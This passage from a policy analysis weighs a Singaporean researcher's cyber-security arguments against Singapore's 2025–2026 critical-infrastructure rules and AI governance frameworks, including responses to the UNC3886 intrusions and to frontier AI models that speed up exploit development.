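The UN has been more specific. According to IISD, the old working group's final report of July 2025 noted that AI and quantum computing were expanding opportunities for development, but that AI systems needed to be safe and secure. A year later, governments said more about attackers, describing AI as a "force multiplier", according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). They said it automates the search for weaknesses in software, speeds up attacks, makes convincing phishing messages and deepfakes easy to produce in bulk, and lets people with few resources attempt operations they once couldn't. France, Japan and Brazil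 were among the states that raised these dangers.

It is less clear what the forum should do about them. Some delegations did not want it to duplicate the UN's other discussions of AI. López co-chairs one of these, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva two weeks before the July plenary. Co-chairing it should help her keep the two from overlapping, although EU Cyber Direct warns that they could easily run side by side without informing each other.

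There is still a case for discussing AI in a forum open to every state. At a United Nations discussion of AI and cyber security that July, one speaker suggested that the vast majority of states might have felt left out of the latest debates on the subject. Many of these states also lack specialists who can judge what a new model can do, so Tan and Ang's study groups may be most useful on AI. The first thematic group can test demand for such advice in December, when it will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure.

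## How do his arguments bear on critical infrastructure and AI governance in Singapore?

Tan has written for years about protecting hospitals, banks and government networks, and in 2026 Singapore's government began to treat infrastructure security and advanced AI as parts of one problem. His advice fits the new security measures fairly well, since both emphasise preparation, recovery and information sharing. It is much less useful for dealing with companies that develop AI models, because his articles on infrastructure do not discuss them.

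### What he recommends

Tan doubts that Singapore can deter attackers. In his working paper *Cyber Deterrence in Singapore*, he argued that the technology for an attack is cheap, that it is hard to establish who carried one out, and that punishing the culprit is harder still. He recommended a mechanism for deciding how to respond, resilient systems, and shared responsibility for security, among other measures. Tan (2018) still thought that better detection and more accurate attribution would strengthen deterrence.

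In *A Small State Perspective on the Evolving Nature of Cyber Conflict*, published in *PRISM*, Tan (2020) adds that retaliation is especially dangerous for a small country because it might hit the wrong state or provoke a stronger one. He therefore thinks Singapore's best protection is diplomacy that helps to establish international norms. He also argues that Singapore should prepare for attacks at home. Communities should hold cyber drills as they hold fire drills, businesses should practise their responses and keep backup systems, and the government should coordinate these efforts.

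In his May 2020 commentary, *Cyber Attacks on Healthcare Systems*, Tan argued that governments should share warnings about attacks on hospitals, spend more on protection, and stop sheltering criminals who attack hospitals abroad. He wanted other governments to share warnings as the Czech authorities had. After an attack in March forced Brno University Hospital to postpone operations and move patients, they warned their allies in April that more attacks on hospitals were coming. Tan based his proposals on the UN norms, but conceded that the norms do not specify how states should cooperate.

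RSIS's *China-based hacking groups* (2023) says the first of Tan's two 2023 opinion pieces examines common types of attack and two alleged Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Storm-0558, but the summary includes no recommendation. The second, *Key Lessons on Cyber Resilience in Singapore*, is more useful here. It defines resilience as the ability to recover from a serious incident and adapt to new threats, and recommends involving everyone who uses digital services, rebuilding public trust after failures, and using regulation from outside cyber security.

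His example of the third lesson is DBS, Singapore's largest bank, whose digital services failed repeatedly in 2023. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks, made DBS hold more capital, keep its branches and cash machines, and stay out of new business ventures while it repaired its systems. This fits awkwardly with Tan's first lesson, where he contrasts Singapore's approach with "punitive measures seen elsewhere", because DBS probably saw MAS's measures as punishment. But the example shows that he does not rely on goodwill alone, which is relevant to the rules Singapore has made since.

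### The intrusions of 2025

On 18 July 2025 Singapore's Coordinating Minister for National Security, K. Shanmugam, announced that a group known as UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The government later disclosed that the group had targeted all four major telecommunications operators. The government's response, Operation Cyber Guardian, took 11 months, according to *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* (Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa, 2026).

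The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) calls this an "attempted cyber intrusion", which seems an understatement given that it took 11 months to deal with. CSA (2026) reports that the operation contained the intrusion, that phone and internet services continued, and that no evidence emerged of stolen customer data. *Cyber Public Private Partnerships*, a speech by Ong, a CSA assistant chief executive, describes the operators as "detecting intrusions", sharing data with the government and carrying out repairs with it. CSA does not report that the intruders used AI. The case shows how long a skilled group can occupy a country's defenders even without an outage, and how much the government depends on private companies to find such a group.

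Shanmugam named the group, UNC3886, but no country. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had linked UNC3886 to China, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "groundless smears", according to Reuters' *China denies link to espionage group accused of attacking Singapore critical infrastructure*. Five years earlier, in *Australia Under Cyber Attack*, Tan (2020) had called attribution a "delicate balancing act" and accepted that governments might withhold a name for reasons of national interest. In *PRISM* he had also argued that naming culprits does little on its own.

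Tan's RSIS colleague Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman defends the government's caution in *As Cyber Threats Grow, Singapore Walks a Careful Line* (2025). He thinks that naming China could inflame xenophobia at home and make Singapore appear to side with the United States. He also admits that silence may embolden attackers and that the public may not grasp how serious the threat is. The second risk is a problem for Tan, who wants ordinary people to take part in cyber defence.

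### AI guidance and binding security rules

Singapore has published a good deal of voluntary guidance on AI for companies, but its rules for critical information infrastructure (CII) are binding on the owners.

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework (2020) | Organisations that use AI | No |
| Generative AI version (2024) | Developers of models and applications, and policymakers | No |
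| AI Verify (2022) | Companies that want to test their AI systems | No |
| Agentic AI version (2026) | Organisations that deploy AI agents | No |
| National AI Strategy (2019, revised 2023) | Mainly the government itself | No, it is a plan |
| Cybersecurity Code of Practice | CII owners | Yes |
| Cyber Trust Mark, Level 5 | CII owners, by the end of 2027 | Yes |

The generative AI framework covers nine subjects: accountability, data, trusted development, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where an image or text came from), safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their systems against international principles. Its developers have since extended the framework to generative AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework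 for Agentic AI*.

The newest framework covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a database or making a payment. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, make people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell its users what it can do.

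The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wants a person to approve an AI agent's high-stakes or irreversible actions. It recognises that people tend to trust automated systems too much, so it also suggests recording how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. An engineer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading the requests. In 2025, Tan raised a similar question about military decisions. Armed forces could use the same measurements in an exercise, though Tan has not discussed IMDA's suggestion.

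An organisation that ignores this guidance may still break the law. A bank whose agent leaks customers' details would be liable under Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, and MAS could act against the bank as it did against DBS. Tan's third lesson therefore suggests one way to govern AI without an AI law, though he does not propose it himself: existing regulators could deal with failures in their own sectors. However, MAS can punish a bank in Singapore but has much less power over a foreign company that developed the bank's model.

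### How frontier AI changed the demands on owners

When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not installed the fix. CSA's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (15 April 2026) warned that the most capable models could reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and build attacks from months to hours. A hospital that installs fixes once a month could then be exposed for weeks. CSA had no sign of such misuse at the time. It advised organisations to fix serious flaws quickly, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and use AI to find their own weaknesses first.

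That same month Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June CSA said Mythos demonstrated that AI can speed up both finding flaws and building attacks. Epoch AI (June 2026), in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The case for installing fixes faster holds even if the gain in finding flaws is small, because an attacker can exploit a flaw that someone else has already found and published.

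In May, CSA wrote to the boards and senior executives of all CII owners. Tan Kiat How, a Senior Minister of State, told parliament about the letter on 5 May, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). In the letter, David Koh, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, warned that the assumptions behind owners' existing controls and response plans "may no longer be valid". Boards should commission a review of whether their defences are still adequate, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*. Addressing boards instead of IT departments makes practical sense because an IT manager may know that a payment system needs urgent repair but lack the authority to shut it down for a night or the money to replace it.

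In a separate measure on 2 March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government told CII owners to obtain Level 5 certification, the highest level of the Cyber Trust Mark, by the end of 2027. MDDI's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners (Factsheet)* (2026) specifies that the requirement covers ordinary business systems that surround the critical ones and that the law did not already regulate in the same way. Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa connect the requirement with Operation Cyber Guardian, which found that intruders were increasingly entering through such systems.

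A certificate shows that an organisation has adopted good practices, but the organisation may still fail against a determined intruder. CSA's planned changes to its binding code would test its defences more directly. In *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (July 2026), CSA promised guidance on simulated attacks and on searching networks for hidden intruders. Boards would have to keep a written plan for managing and recovering from cyber risks and review it every year. Owners would also need a full programme of exercises, and CSA would work with them to install threat detection systems. CSA planned to issue the code later in 2026, along with a separate one for critical systems that run on cloud services.

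### Where his advice matches the measures

Tan's arguments match Singapore's practice most closely on exercises and recovery. In 2020 he wanted businesses to run exercises, and CSA now intends to require CII owners to do so. Singapore's largest national exercise so far, in 2025, involved nearly 500 people from CSA, the armed forces and 11 critical sectors. Tan also saw government as a coordinator, which describes its role in Operation Cyber Guardian quite well.

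Tan's arguments match Singapore's policy less closely on information sharing. In his article on health care, he asked governments to warn one another, whereas Singapore's newest arrangement is domestic. The government plans to give CII owners threat detection systems and some classified intelligence. This is closer to Tan's 2018 call for collective responsibility and his later calls to work with companies. According to Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa, the government will share the intelligence selectively, presumably because every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

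Singapore is also working with other governments, much as Tan recommends. CSA's *Press Releases* for October 2026 describe S$30 million in funding over five years for cyber training in Southeast Asia, part of it on AI-related risks, and an agreement with India on exchanging information and responding to incidents.

These similarities don't show that Tan influenced the government. Drills, backups and information sharing are standard advice, and in a 2023 article he took several of his lessons from Singapore's existing policy. Their methods also differ, as Tan mostly writes about encouraging and educating, whereas CSA sets deadlines and minimum requirements.

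In 2023 Tan pointed out that Singaporeans can use cash when payment systems fail and telephone a hospital when its website is down. He was not writing about AI, but his point may become more important as organisations adopt it, because such alternatives work only while somebody still knows how to run them. IMDA's latest framework warns that employees who hand their work to AI agents may lose their skills, which could affect business continuity. Before automating a job, a CII owner could usefully ask whether staff would still be able to do it by hand a year later.

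### What he leaves to others

Tan's articles on infrastructure do not cover the testing of AI models, the liability of their developers or the labelling of AI-generated content, partly because he wrote two of the main ones before ChatGPT existed and partly because of his subject. In *PRISM* he limited the parties to a cyber conflict to states and the groups they sponsor. But Anthropic, a private company, decided who could use Mythos Preview, and its decision affected the security of infrastructure in countries that had no say in it. The UN norms apply to states, so they offer little guidance on what such a company should do.

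Jose Miguelito Enriquez, who studies digital governance at RSIS, assessed the draft of the generative AI framework in *Singapore's Proposal on Global Generative AI Governance* (January 2024), so his criticisms apply to that version. He approved of its plan to divide responsibility between those who develop a model and those who build applications on it. The plan is based on cloud computing, where the provider typically secures its servers and the customer secures the data and programs it puts on them.

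This division matters for infrastructure. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that a local firm built on a foreign company's model, and the assistant reveals patients' records. Each of the three organisations could blame the others. Tan's principle of collective responsibility would encourage them to cooperate on security beforehand, but it does not settle who should compensate the patients.

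Enriquez was more doubtful about labels for AI-generated images and videos, which he thought would work only if everyone agreed on a single standard that is hard to tamper with. Tan's closest advice, in *PRISM*, is to counter false information with media literacy, independent fact-checking and open communication. The two approaches are compatible, and media literacy has the advantage of not depending on propagandists to label their fakes. Enriquez also found the draft weak on copyright and wanted developers to report their energy use and carbon emissions.

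Most of these measures do not reach small businesses. Gaurav Keerthi (2026), in *Why Singapore's AI Push Needs a Cyber Layer*, argues that the government is paying these businesses to adopt AI without making sure that they can do it safely. Many now build software by describing what they want to an AI system, and cannot judge the code that it produces. He cites a 2025 test by the security company Veracode, in which 45 per cent of the code generated by more than 100 models introduced known weaknesses, though newer models may do better.

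He proposes that businesses spend at least 10% of any grant they receive for digital technology or AI on security. His best argument is that an attack on one business can harm other businesses' customers. In 2025 a ransomware attack on a printing company, Toppan Next Tech, exposed the data of more than 11,000 customers of DBS and Bank of China, many of whom had never dealt with the printer. The certification rules of March 2026 would not necessarily prevent a repeat, because they cover owners of critical information infrastructure, their auditors and certain licensed security firms, but not ordinary suppliers such as printers.

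Tan puts considerable faith in educating people and businesses. Keerthi does not mention Tan but disagrees with him on this important point. He thinks small firms mainly lack the staff and money to protect themselves, so telling them about the danger achieves little. By early 2026 fewer than one in 400 of them had earned Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate. That figure supports Keerthi's view, although some firms may be reasonably secure without having applied for the certificate.

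Keerthi's ratio is harder to justify. He takes it from mature companies, which spend about 11 per cent of their IT budgets on security, but a small firm may need a larger share because some costs do not shrink with its size. A S$5,000 grant would provide S$500 for security, and protection costs money every year. Keerthi is a former deputy chief executive of CSA and knows the subject well, but he also founded a company that sells security services to small businesses and could profit from the rule. Pooled services, which he would allow, might be the most cost-effective option, since a hundred firms with S$500 each could share a specialist that none could hire alone.
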